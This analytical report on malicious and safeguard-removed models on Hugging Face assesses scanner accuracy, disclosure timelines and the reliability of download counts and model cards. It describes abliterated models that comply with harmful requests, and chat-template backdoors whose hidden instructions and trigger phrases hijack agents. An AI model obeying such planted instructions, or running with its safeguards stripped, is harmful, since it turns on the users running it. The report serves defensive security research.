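### Models with safeguards removed

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 had labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all terms for models altered to refuse fewer requests. These models made up about 0.2% of the hub.

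Two months later, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. That is nearly double the earlier count, but the two figures don't show how much the number grew over the summer, because the September census searched more widely. It used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and also covered everything published by known producers. GPT-5 rejected about 30% of the 17,727 initial candidates as irrelevant.

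The census also shows that counting repositories exaggerates the number of different models. Two-thirds of the repositories, 8,164, held compressed versions of existing models, and only 3,471 held original altered models. The copies still matter for judging access, because compression lets more people run a model and a copy can remain available after the original is removed.

A label shows that the publisher expects the model to answer requests that the original would refuse. If the model is capable, those answers can help an attacker. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which the open model GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. A stated purpose is stronger evidence of likely misuse than the label alone. In October, Hugging Face took down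 a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher described as "abliterated for offensive cyber", but left up other unrestricted models from the same account.

The label doesn't show that the alteration worked, because publishers usually test their own models, if they test them at all. It also doesn't show that the model is good at attacking computers, since a small model that never refuses may still give useless answers. A download doesn't show what the user plans to do with the model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, says that it simply makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but objects to a hub making the results available to everyone.

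These labels are also poor evidence that a file will harm whoever downloads it. Düzgün's five malicious models carried such labels, but even if the September census had included all five, they would have made up about one in 2,400 of its repositories.

Software that depends on these models is better evidence of use than a label, because it shows that developers are building on the models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also covers GitHub, where 1,643 repositories held applications that included an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default. Some of those applications may be for fiction or security testing.

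### How much warning did chat templates give?

Chat templates are the best-documented case of a hub risk that went from demonstration to live attack.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Patrick Peng disclosed a flaw that let a template run code on the user's computer |
| June 2025 | Pillar Security privately reported hidden template instructions to Hugging Face and LM Studio |
| 9 July 2025 | Pillar Security published its demonstration |
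| January 2026 | Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF models and found no malicious template |
| 4 February 2026 | Fogel and colleagues published their first measurements |
| 21 November 2026 | The timdedid account began uploading its models |
| 26 November 2026 | Mir2k added its hidden instruction, and Düzgün scanned the hub |

The 2024 flaw belongs to a separate line of attack. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) explains that the library llama-cpp-python ran templates without a sandbox, and that the same mistake turned up in SGLang two years later. It also lists two sandbox escapes in Jinja2 itself, which Jinja2's developers have since fixed. The attackers in November did not need any of these flaws.

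The warning time for hidden instructions depends on which disclosure it is measured from. Pillar Security reported the technique privately 533 days before the first known live attack and published it 500 days before. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), which measured the technique, first appeared 290 days before the attack. Anyone who learned of the technique from that paper had a little over half as much warning as someone who read Pillar's original demonstration.

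These are also upper limits, because an earlier attack may have gone unnoticed. Hodgkinson's scan makes an attack before January 2026 less likely, but doesn't rule one out. He processed roughly one file per repository and ended up with about 50 templates worth inspecting. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in the hub's GGUF files. A repository often contains several compressed versions of a model, and Pillar Security had warned that an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a poisoned one in another. Hodgkinson's conclusion that the risk was "plausible but currently unexploited" was therefore too strong for the whole hub, though fair for the templates he read.

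Much of the warning time was wasted. In June 2025, Hugging Face told Pillar Security that the problem was not a vulnerability and that the company would make no immediate changes. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users were responsible for choosing models they trusted. Fogel and colleagues later uploaded poisoned models as a test, and one passed all of Hugging Face's scans without a warning. They also reported their results to both companies, and neither committed to a fix.

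### Can one sequence support a prediction?

In this case, the published technique took about sixteen months to reach criminals. One case isn't enough to predict whether the next technique will take two months or five years.

The case is also a biased choice, since it attracts attention only because an attack followed. Researchers demonstrate many techniques that criminals may never use. EvilModel, a 2021 study, hid malware in the weights themselves, and five years later Düzgün still cites it as laboratory work. An analyst who predicted attacks sixteen months after every demonstration would have been wrong about EvilModel.

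Some attacks come without warning. Düzgün found no earlier public report of Mir2k's combination of a program placed after the last tensor and a template that the attacker activates later. Parts of the method were familiar, but nobody could have begun tracking the full combination in advance.

It is also unclear whether the demonstrations predicted the attacks or helped cause them. The timdedid template follows the pattern Fogel and colleagues had measured, with a trigger phrase and a hijacked agent. The attacker might have read their paper or worked out the idea independently, since it is simple once someone knows what a template does. If publication helped, the interval partly measures how quickly criminals read research, and it could shorten as AI agents do more of the work of building attacks.

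The sequence is a reason to start monitoring earlier, whatever the chance of an attack in any particular month. Someone who had kept every template since July 2025 could now check whether November's attacks were the first.

To make a forecast, analysts would need to list techniques as researchers publish them, before anyone knows which will succeed. For each technique, they would need to record the publication date, set a fixed definition of live use and check the hub regularly. If 20 techniques had been on the list for two years and criminals had used six of them, analysts could estimate a two-year rate of 30%, with wide uncertainty. The first entries could be the two other hiding places in GGUF files that Düzgün has so far reproduced only in the lab.

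## How many alerts are real attacks?

Very few alerts are real attacks. Ali and Case ran four static scanners (ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit) on 10,000 models from their large scan. At least one scanner flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of those as malicious. The other 557 used functions from the scanners' forbidden lists for innocent purposes.

### Precision, recall and base rate

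Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. Here it was 8 out of 565, or 1.4%, so an analyst had to open about 71 models for each malicious one.

ModelShield found 5 of the 8 malicious models, so its recall (the share of malicious models that a method finds) was 62.5%. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading library before their payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. Eight models are too few for a firm estimate, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 31% to 86%.

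The base rate, the share of all examined models that are malicious, was at least 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. The true figure could be higher because the manual inspection covered only the 565 flagged models. A malicious model that every tool missed would not be counted, so the recall may be overstated too.

If the 3,139 repositories that Hugging Face gained on an average day in 2025 resembled this sample, the four scanners would raise about 177 alerts a day, of which two or three would be correct. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need nearly 30 hours to check them. The analyst could save work by running ModelShield only on the models that static scanners flag. At its average of 17.8 seconds per model, this would take under three hours for the 565 flagged models in the sample, compared with 49 hours for all 10,000. But the analyst would then miss the three malicious models that ModelShield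 failed to detect.

### How 83% becomes 1.2%

Developers usually measure a scanner on a test set in which malicious models are common. Most of the recent studies share a set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models, which Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall. A quarter of these models are malicious. When Ali and Case ran PickleScan on this set, it flagged 79 of the malicious models and 16 of the harmless ones, a precision of 83%.

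The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 models of which 8 are malicious.

| | Test set | Hub sample |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 84 | 8 |
| Correct alerts (94.0% of malicious models) | 79 | 7.5 |
| Harmless models | 252 | 9,992 |
| False alerts (6.3% of harmless models) | 16 | 634 |
| Precision | 79 / 95 = 83% | 7.5 / 642 = 1.2% |

PickleScan works exactly as well in both columns. The difference is that the test set has three harmless models for every malicious one and the hub sample has 1,249, so the same small error rate produces far more false alerts. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless models that a scanner wrongly flags, then:

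precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

At this base rate, a scanner that catches every malicious model must wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,250 harmless models for at least half its alerts to be correct. No static scanner has a false-alarm rate near that low. *DITTO* presents one of the most accurate static scanners, which examines how a pickle file uses each function instead of relying on the function's name. On the paper's benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, so about 93% of its alerts were correct. With the same error rates, only about 10% of its alerts would be correct on the hub sample.

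The drop also shows up in practice. ModelTracer, a research tool that records what a model does while loading, wrongly flagged none of the 252 harmless models in a test by Kellas and colleagues. But in the tool's original study of Hugging Face models, 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms, according to Ali and Case. The test result is compatible with the tool wrongly flagging about 1% of harmless models, which on a hub is enough for false alarms to outnumber real finds.

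The evidence for RE-MOAT is stronger. Digregorio and colleagues ran it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face and confirmed that all 23 files it flagged were malicious. Its false-alarm rate is therefore very probably below one in 25,000. They did not check the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the test does not measure recall.

The calculated 1.2% is close to the 1.4% that Ali and Case measured, but this is partly luck. Their figure is for four scanners together, and their test set contains only pickle models, while many models on the hub contain nothing a pickle scanner can examine. Fickling flagged all 252 harmless models in the test. If it had also flagged every harmless model in the hub sample, there would have been nearly 10,000 alerts instead of 565.

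PickleScan's false-alarm rate also depends on the files it examines. *DITTO* reports that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%, which would bring its precision on the hub sample down to 0.3%. But those 706 were unusual, because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had marked the other 21 "unsafe". Among 8,859 files from popular repositories that had valid results, the hub had marked the same 21 "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". An analyst who treats both labels as alerts would have 144 times as many to check as one who counts only "unsafe".

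### One scanner, several scores

The first two columns of results below come from the shared test set. The last column shows how many of ModelShield's 41 finds on Hugging Face each tool detected.

| Scanner | Harmless test models wrongly flagged (of 252) | Malicious test models found (of 84) | ModelShield's finds detected (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 75 (89%) | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 16 | 79 (94%) | 23 (56%) |
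| Fickling | 252 | 2 (2%) | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 82 (98%) | 38 (93%) |
| ModelShield | 0 | 47 (56%) | 41 (by definition) |

In Ali and Case's breakdown by format, Fickling flagged all 19 finds in plain pickle files, and ModelAudit flagged all 22 in other formats. This contradicts their conclusion that ModelShield caught models that no other scanner detected. Fickling and ModelAudit together would have missed none of these finds, but they would also have produced a great many false alarms.

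Fickling's results depend heavily on how it is run. Ali and Case found that it could not read PyTorch's archives and caught only 2 malicious test models. Digregorio and colleagues ran an earlier version on almost the same set, and it caught every malicious model but wrongly flagged 96 harmless ones. Their description of Fickling includes loading restrictions as well as file analysis, which may explain much of the difference.

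A scanner can also avoid mistakes by not giving a verdict. In *Beyond F1* (2026), ModelScan scored 100% for both precision and recall, but only on the 67 of 135 labelled groups of test files for which it returned a verdict. It correctly passed 45 of the 65 harmless groups and gave no verdict on the other 20. Subtracting these from the totals shows that it caught 22 of the 70 malicious groups and gave no verdict on the other 48. Its recall is 31% if those 48 count as misses, as they would for someone who needs to know whether a file is safe.

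### Errors in the test set

The 84 malicious test models don't represent everything an attacker might upload. Kellas and colleagues built two of them and took the other 82 from models that two earlier scanners had detected. An attack that nobody had detected by then could not be in the set, so the high recall of the static scanners may partly reflect how the set was assembled.

The harmless half is also unbalanced. It covers 16 software libraries, but 51 of its 252 models belong to one image-recognition library, YOLOv11. PickleBall wrongly refused 36 of those 51 models but only 15 of the other 201, so excluding YOLOv11 would lower its error rate from 20% to 7%.

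Some of the "malicious" models do very little. Of the 37 that ModelShield missed, Ali and Case found 16 that only print text. Another four write a small file to a harmless location, with a name such as YOUAREHACKED.txt. Nine others could not run properly in the test environment because they needed Windows or a missing package, and a few were broken.

One of the 84 has no payload. It is a copy of a model that classifies tweets by sentiment, and every flag on it was counted as a correct detection. Digregorio and colleagues found that PickleBall and Fickling flag it because their allowlists don't cover the library it needs, while ModelTracer flags it because other software loaded with the model opens a network connection. ModelTracer's original study was one of the two sources for the malicious test models, so this false alarm may be how the file got into the set.

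Digregorio and colleagues moved this file to the harmless group and left out three models that work only on Windows. They then relabelled 21 more as harmless because none of them could compromise a computer. Eighteen of these print a message or do something similar. Of the other three, one has a syntax error, one prepares code but never runs it, and one calls a script missing from the set.

The relabelling raised RE-MOAT's recall from 74% to 100% but lowered ModelScan's precision from 82% to 61%. Of ModelScan's 89 alerts, which did not change, 73 counted as correct under the old labels and 54 under the new ones.

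The new labels clearly favour RE-MOAT, but Digregorio and colleagues published both sets of results and did not change the tool's rules to fit the new labels. Their definition is reasonable for a tool meant to protect the user's computer. A company that wants to block all unexpected code should use the old labels when choosing a scanner.

### Published counts

Four research scans have counted malicious models on Hugging Face. In the table, "Malspark" is Düzgün's November 2026 scan, which he published on a site of that name. The table also includes a much larger figure from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, which reports results from the company's commercial scanner, Guardian, up to 1 April 2025.

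| Scan | Count | Population | Formats | Method | What counted | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 41 | 105,000 models uploaded March to May 2026 | 36 file types | Loads and runs each model | Harmful behaviour, including proofs of concept | 3.9 |
| RE-MOAT | 23 | 77,974 files from repositories last updated in 2025 | PyTorch and Keras | Loads each file | Behaviour outside the permitted list, confirmed by hand | 2.9 |
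| MalHug (historical) | 91 | About 705,000 models, up to July 2024 | Pickle, Keras and TensorFlow | Static analysis and manual review | Malicious code, including proofs of concept | 1.3 |
| Malspark | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories, November 2026 | GGUF | Checks chat templates and bytes after the weights | Hidden programs or instructions in live attacks | 0.015 |
| Guardian | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories, up to April 2025 | Many | Static scanning | Any "unsafe" or "suspicious" issue | 367 |

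Guardian's rate is about 24,000 times Malspark's, mostly because the two scans had different targets. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the publisher intended, so it counts models that deserve caution, including ordinary ones that use a risky feature. Düzgün looked for only two ways of attacking people through GGUF models.

Pooling the four research scans would not give a better estimate. Together they found 160 malicious models or files among about 4.2 million examined, or 0.38 per 10,000. But nearly four-fifths of the items examined come from the Malspark scan, which would not have flagged a malicious pickle file. Malspark's rate in the table is misleading even for GGUF files, because only 226,310 of the repositories it scanned contained any. Dividing by that number instead gives 0.22 per 10,000, about 14 times the rate in the table.

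The scans also count different things. RE-MOAT counts files, and one repository can contain many. MalHug's total includes 133,058 repositories that were empty apart from a description, which lowers its rate. ModelShield examined recent uploads, while Düzgün examined everything online on one day, after the hub had already removed other malicious models. Some models may also appear in more than one scan.

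Each method also misses different attacks. RE-MOAT's survey covered only attacks that run when a model is loaded. Of the 41 malicious files ModelShield found, 19 acted only once someone used the model. If the files RE-MOAT surveyed were similar, it would have missed nearly half of the malicious ones.

None of the five figures is a full count of attacks on the hub. A survey that only opens model files would have missed the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found, because its malicious code was in a separate Python script.

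### Two attacks among 41 finds

Ali and Case describe only two of ModelShield's 41 finds as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell. The other, test-lora-weights, imitated an adapter. When loaded, it sent the user name, machine details and environment variables to outside servers.

Most of the other titles make the model's purpose clear. At least 31 of the 41 contain "poc" (proof of concept) or "bypass", as in picklescan-bypass-poc. Eight are less obvious, such as "hazard" and "security-test-xss". Three accounts published 19 of the models, and 35 models had no recorded downloads.

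Counting both the reverse shell and the false adapter as attacks seems right, though there is some doubt about each. The account behind the reverse shell was called LQCTestingSpace, and the false adapter had "test" in its name and no recorded downloads. But environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, which a demonstration has no need to send anywhere, and a working reverse shell endangers anyone who loads the model, whatever the publisher intended.

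Ali and Case found 105 more malicious models among the 224,164 that ModelShield scanned after the main test. Again, they called only two real-world malware. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model. The other posed as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield flagged it three hours after its upload.

The two periods together produced 146 finds among 329,164 models. Four of the finds were live attacks, or about one per 82,000 models. If only live attacks count as correct, the base rate is far below the 0.08% used earlier. With the same error rates, about one PickleScan alert in 5,600 would be correct.

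### Should proofs of concept count?

The best reason to include proofs of concept is that their code runs, and the publisher could later replace a harmless payload with a damaging one, much as Mir2k did with its chat templates. JFrog (2025) takes this view of vgg16_light, a model that opens the Windows calculator, and counts another scanner's failure to mark it "unsafe" as a missed threat.

Including proof-of-concept models also makes counts easier to reproduce, because analysts can agree more easily on whether a file runs a command than on why the publisher put it there. A "poc" label is also weak evidence that a file is harmless, since an attacker can write "poc" in a title too. The most downloaded of ModelShield's 41 finds was a model called joblib-scanner-bypass-poc, with 192 downloads, compared with 108 for the reverse shell.

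But a count that includes proofs of concept partly measures how busy researchers are. One account published nine of the 41 finds, most of which differ mainly in the Python function they use to get past a scanner. If ten more researchers did the same work, the number of malicious models could rise sharply without any increase in crime. Kellas and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the rate of malicious uploads increased fivefold over a year. Figures like that are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the uploads were tests.

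Proofs of concept also distort recall. Researchers upload bypass demonstrations because they have found something a scanner misses, so a collection full of them will make that scanner look poor. This probably explains much of the fall in ModelScan's recall from 89% on the test set to 29% on ModelShield's finds, since many of those finds have "modelscan" in their titles. Hugging Face's own scanning had fully flagged only 6 of the 41 finds, and it had flagged one of the two that Ali and Case called real-world malware.

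Some demonstrations are available to almost no one. One Hugging Face repository holds a test file for a vulnerability report, and the publisher grants access only to the assigned reviewer. The description page says that the file is not a usable model and asks others not to request access. Publishing it is not an attack on the hub's users, although a scanner with access would be right to flag it.

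The sensible solution is to publish separate totals for live attacks, proofs of concept and unsettled cases, along with the list of models. Ali and Case name all 41 models, so others can check their judgement. Judging by the titles, 2 are live attacks, at least 31 are proofs of concept and up to 8 are unsettled. The two reverse-shell models that ReversingLabs reported in 2025 would belong in the unsettled group, because they looked like a test but contained a working attack.

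The distinction matters much less to a hub deciding what to block, because it has good reason to stop ordinary users from loading any file that runs unexpected commands. But an estimate of how many criminals use the hub would be useless if it mixed the groups.

### When the counter sells a scanner

Protect AI has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, because its announcement promotes Guardian and invites readers to book a demonstration. That doesn't make the figure of 51,700 wrong, and the company explains that its broad definition covers risks as well as overtly malicious code. But the announcement doesn't give the precision of these alerts or the number that came from live attacks.

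In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) cited the number without much of that context to support the claim that the problem of malicious models had "scaled". The number was already a year old and covered "unsafe or suspicious" issues rather than confirmed malware.

In an older count, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that could execute arbitrary code. That is at most 0.8%, compared with 3.7% in 2025. The increase is not good evidence of more attacks, because the company added new detection methods and file formats in the meantime.

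Protect AI also runs huntr, a bug bounty programme that rewards researchers for finding security flaws. In October 2024 it began asking them for flaws in model files, and by April 2025 it had received more than 200 reports. Such reports can leave test files on the hub, including the restricted one described above. One of ModelShield's finds has "mfv" in its title, probably short for huntr's "Model File Vulnerabilities" programme. Protect AI is paying for research that can add to the number of files its scanner flags. The reports could easily account for much of a count as small as ModelShield's, though not for 51,700 models.

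JFrog has a commercial interest in showing that other scanners raise too many alerts. In March 2025, it announced that more than 96% of the pickle models marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face were false positives, and offered its own scanner as the solution. JFrog added in a press release that this scanner had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. If some of those are harmless demonstrations like the calculator model, fewer than 25 are real attacks.

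The 96% figure is nevertheless believable. Ali and Case, who don't sell a scanner, found that 98.6% of their static alerts were false. Hugging Face's guide to JFrog's scanner also acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog counted the calculator model as a real threat, so a stricter definition of a threat would raise its false-positive figure.

Academic researchers have an incentive too, since a paper about a new scanner is more impressive if the scanner makes no mistakes. ModelShield, RE-MOAT and *DITTO* each come out best on the measures their own developers emphasise. The most useful comparisons therefore come from people who test somebody else's tool, or who publish results under labels that don't favour their own.

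Outsiders can correct some errors. Protect AI's findings database is now part of a paid product from Palo Alto Networks, and the company's *Reporting New Threats* explains how to dispute a classification. But their corrections won't reveal the precision of the whole database, because people will mostly challenge alerts about models they use.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of Model Context Protocol servers, used a better method. Before reporting how common any security weakness was, it manually checked a sample of 294 scanner findings and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Overall precision was 56%, ranging from 17% to 93% depending on the type of weakness. These figures are much higher than the 1.4% for malicious models, partly because careless code is far more common than attacks.

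Comparing the results of several scanners is not enough to tell how many alerts are real attacks. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on a registry of skills, which are add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings, or 38%. Disagreement shows that at least one scanner is wrong or uses a different definition, but it doesn't show which.

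Protect AI could apply the sampling method to its 51,700 models with little effort. If analysts examined 300 models chosen at random and found four live attacks, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 690, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 270 to 1,700.

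## How far can download counts, model cards and other metadata be trusted?

After confirming that a model is malicious, analysts usually want to know how many people it reached and where it came from. Hugging Face has fields for both, but publishers fill in much of this metadata themselves, and the numbers that the site calculates don't always measure what their names suggest.

| Field | Who supplies it | What it records | How it can mislead |
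|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Hugging Face | Requests for certain files over the last 30 days | One machine can add hundreds, and some real downloads add nothing |
| Likes | Users | Accounts that like the repository | Fake accounts can like it too |
| Creation date | Hugging Face | When the repository first appeared | The publisher can add or replace files later |
| Commit date | Often the publisher's computer | When someone saved a change | Git accepts whatever date that computer gives |
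| Model card | Publisher | The publisher's description | It may be empty, exaggerated or copied |
| Parent model, licence, training data | Publisher | The model's origin and terms of use | Any of them may be missing or false |
| Scan status | Hugging Face and outside companies | Scanner results | Most alerts are false, and scanners miss some attacks |

### How Hugging Face counts downloads

A model may consist of dozens of files, so counting every file would credit one user with dozens of downloads. Hugging Face tries to avoid this by designating certain "query files" for each library and adding one download whenever its servers receive a request for one of them (*Models Download Stats*). If the publisher hasn't specified a library, the usual query file is `config.json`, which contains the model's settings.

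The rule covers both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details such as its size or version. Hugging Face's Python library usually sends a HEAD request when a program loads a model, to check whether the copy on disk is up to date. A server that restarts 50 times a day can therefore add 50 downloads to the count without fetching the model again.

GGUF repositories have no single query file, so each GGUF file downloaded counts separately. Copying a whole repository with twelve compressed versions of a model adds twelve downloads. Reading only the start of a GGUF file also adds at least one, so a survey like Düzgün's probably raises the counts of the models it examines.

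The rule can also miss real downloads. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the hub counts nothing if a repository has no recognised query file, or if the user's software fetches the weights without requesting that file. Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently, treating everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. A dataset with 1,000 downloads may therefore have reached more people than a model with the same number.

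Hugging Face's standard download count covers only the last 30 days, so a model that thousands of people still have on their computers can show almost no downloads. Hugging Face also offers an all-time count, but in July 2026 a developer who had been saving it once a day reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that it sometimes fell. A running total shouldn't fall, so Hugging Face may be later removing some requests from the count, as the developer suspected.

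Automated traffic keeps some old models near the top of download rankings. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. With access to Hugging Face's internal records, they could count each user at most once per day for each model. For some analyses, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

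Both corrections make sense for measuring popularity, but the second could mislead a security team. A test server that loads an old pickle model every night is exposed to any malicious code in the file, even if nobody looks at the model's output. Such servers often hold access keys, which makes them attractive targets.

### Why 126 downloads are not 126 victims

ModelShield flagged one malicious model within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. The hub had counted 126 requests, which could have come from as many as 126 people or from a single badly configured server.

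More than two requests a minute is a lot for a model that has just appeared, and many were probably automated. Security companies fetch new uploads to scan them, and other programs copy models to mirrors or collect their metadata. ModelShield also had to download the model before running it. The attacker may have tested the download or inflated the count.

A program that requests only `config.json` never opens the weights, where a pickle payload would be. Even someone who downloads the whole model may not load it, or their settings or operating system may stop the payload from running.

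The number of victims could also exceed the download count. A company may download a model once and copy it to a hundred servers, or people may get it from a mirror. The count can miss direct downloads as well. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in their main test, 35 had no recorded downloads, although ModelShield must have downloaded all of them. These repositories may have lacked a query file, or the researchers may have saved the count before the hub updated it.

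Activity on the computers that ran a model is much stronger evidence of victims than any number of downloads. After the fake Qwen2 attack, for example, Pluto Security watched nine machines start mining cryptocurrency. Hugging Face's own logs would help to separate scanners from ordinary users, but outside researchers can't normally see them. Its *Publisher Analytics* add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan gives organisations anonymised logs of individual requests to their own repositories, so for a malicious model the organisation with access would be the attacker's.

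### Inflated downloads and fake likes

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, which put it first on the hub's trending list. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated both numbers.

At that rate the repository was receiving nearly four downloads a second, or 366 for every like. Downloads are easier to fake than likes because anyone can request a public file repeatedly, while each like needs its own account. The likes also provide better evidence of faking. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts that liked the model had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fit neither pattern. Many real people put digits in their user names, but it is very unlikely that 98% of the accounts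 liking a model would follow one of two patterns by chance.

Some of these accounts also followed anthfu, the owner of the six related repositories that HiddenLayer found. The attempt to look popular therefore gave investigators another link between the repositories.

The inflated count is a poor measure of how many people installed the password stealer, because they would have had to run a file from the repository on a Windows computer. But the fake numbers did put the repository first on the trending list, which presumably brought real visitors. An analyst who dismissed the repository because its numbers were fake would have missed that danger.

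Most models don't have enough likes for this sort of analysis. In Wu and colleagues' crawl, 967,002 repositories were older than 180 days and at least 300 mebibytes, and 93% had fewer than two likes. Among the remaining 66,909, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. It is therefore fairly normal for a model to have many downloads and hardly any likes.

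Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a model works well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models for classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. The rank correlation between downloads and performance never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes negative. The comparison is a little unfair to download counts because the top 100 models had more than 99.99% of the downloads, so the other 400 ranks mostly order models that hardly anyone used. Still, if a high count can't reliably identify a good classifier, it is even weaker evidence that a file is safe.

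### What publishers leave out of model cards

Kadasi and colleagues also had four people check the model cards of those 500 models against 39 items in Hugging Face's template. They found that 96% of the cards gave no information about bias, risks and limitations, and that about 88% of model authors overstated their model's performance. Omissions and exaggerations are too common to be useful signs of an attack.

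Erfan and colleagues measured documentation on a much larger scale in July 2026. They scored their 97,940 AI bills of materials with a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool divides 100 points among five categories and awards them according to the share of fields present.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the file format and version | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
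| Metadata, such as the supplier and purpose | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic details, such as the model's name and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These averages add up to about 57 points. The tool then deducts a percentage from the scores of models that lack several important fields, which brings the mean down to 54.31.

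The tool itself produces the required fields, and the metadata score is 40% for almost every model, so nearly every model gets 28 points before deductions even if its publisher writes nothing useful. The scores therefore don't show that publishers document about half of what users need to know. Scores in the study ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

The score also gives credit for any text in a field, even a placeholder. Nearly all the bills of materials had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.2%) were more than a placeholder. About 73% of the bills listed a licence, 39% listed a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment.

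The 19.51% for model cards probably makes publishers look worse than they are. Seven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were absent from all 97,940 bills of materials. Hugging Face's template asks for intended use, so it is more likely that the tool failed to recognise what publishers wrote than that none of them wrote about it. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's limitations may have affected the results.

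A high score isn't evidence that a model is safe or even original. Many of the 269 models with the top score were compressed copies of well-known models, and such copies can inherit the original's documentation. The fake Privacy Filter would probably have scored about as well as the real one, because the attackers had copied nearly the entire model card.

Erfan and colleagues applied a threshold of 100 downloads, which left only 3.3% of the models they had listed. They almost certainly used downloads over the last 30 days, because Longpre and colleagues found that about 45% of models had at least 200 downloads over their whole lifetime. The threshold therefore excludes most new and obscure models, and older ones that have fallen out of use.

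Kadasi et al. and Wu et al. both found that popular models tend to have fuller cards, so documentation on the rest of the hub is probably worse. The excluded models matter more for security work than their popularity suggests. The threshold would have excluded at least the 35 models ModelShield found that had no recorded downloads, but it would have included the fake Privacy Filter.

### Checking lineage against the weights

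A publisher declares a model's parent by adding a line to the model card. Many publishers forget to add it, which is partly why Longpre and colleagues had to pay people to fill in the gaps. An attacker can also name a famous parent to attract users. The line is only text, so a publisher can name Qwen2 as the parent even if the repository contains no model.

If there are weights, an analyst can compare them with those of the supposed parent. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly. A simple way to measure this is to take the same block of weights from both models, call the numbers *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

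similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Identical blocks score 1. Two unrelated blocks of a million weights each, scattered evenly around zero, will nearly always score within 0.003 of zero. A score of 0.95 would be overwhelming evidence that the two models share an ancestor, regardless of what is written in their model cards. This comparison could have settled whether the timdedid file was Qwen3 or the "Qwen3.8" in one of its titles.

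The test requires only one block from each model. A script can fetch that block without downloading the rest, because the header of a safetensors file gives the position of every block. For a quantised model, the analyst first has to convert the rounded values back into ordinary numbers, which lowers the score a little.

Similarity between two models' weights doesn't show which model came first, because it is the same in both directions. Both may instead derive from a third model that is no longer on the hub. Upload dates can help, but a developer may publish a fine-tuned version before its parent. An adapter is harder to check because it contains only changes to another model's weights.

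Comparing two models' weights can't always show that one was derived from the other. A developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers without using its weights. A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing what the model does, which defeats a simple comparison.

Matching weights don't make a file safe either, because an attacker may have changed only the chat template.

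### Models missing from a snapshot

A crawl of the hub covers only repositories that are public on the day it runs, so it misses deleted and private ones. Access-restricted repositories do appear, but their files are available only to users who accept certain conditions or get the publisher's approval.

In October, Hugging Face removed an "offensive cyber" model published by Audnai, which still offers another version to people who accept conditions. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others. Without an explanation, outsiders can't treat a model's removal as proof that it was malicious, or its continued presence as Hugging Face's approval.

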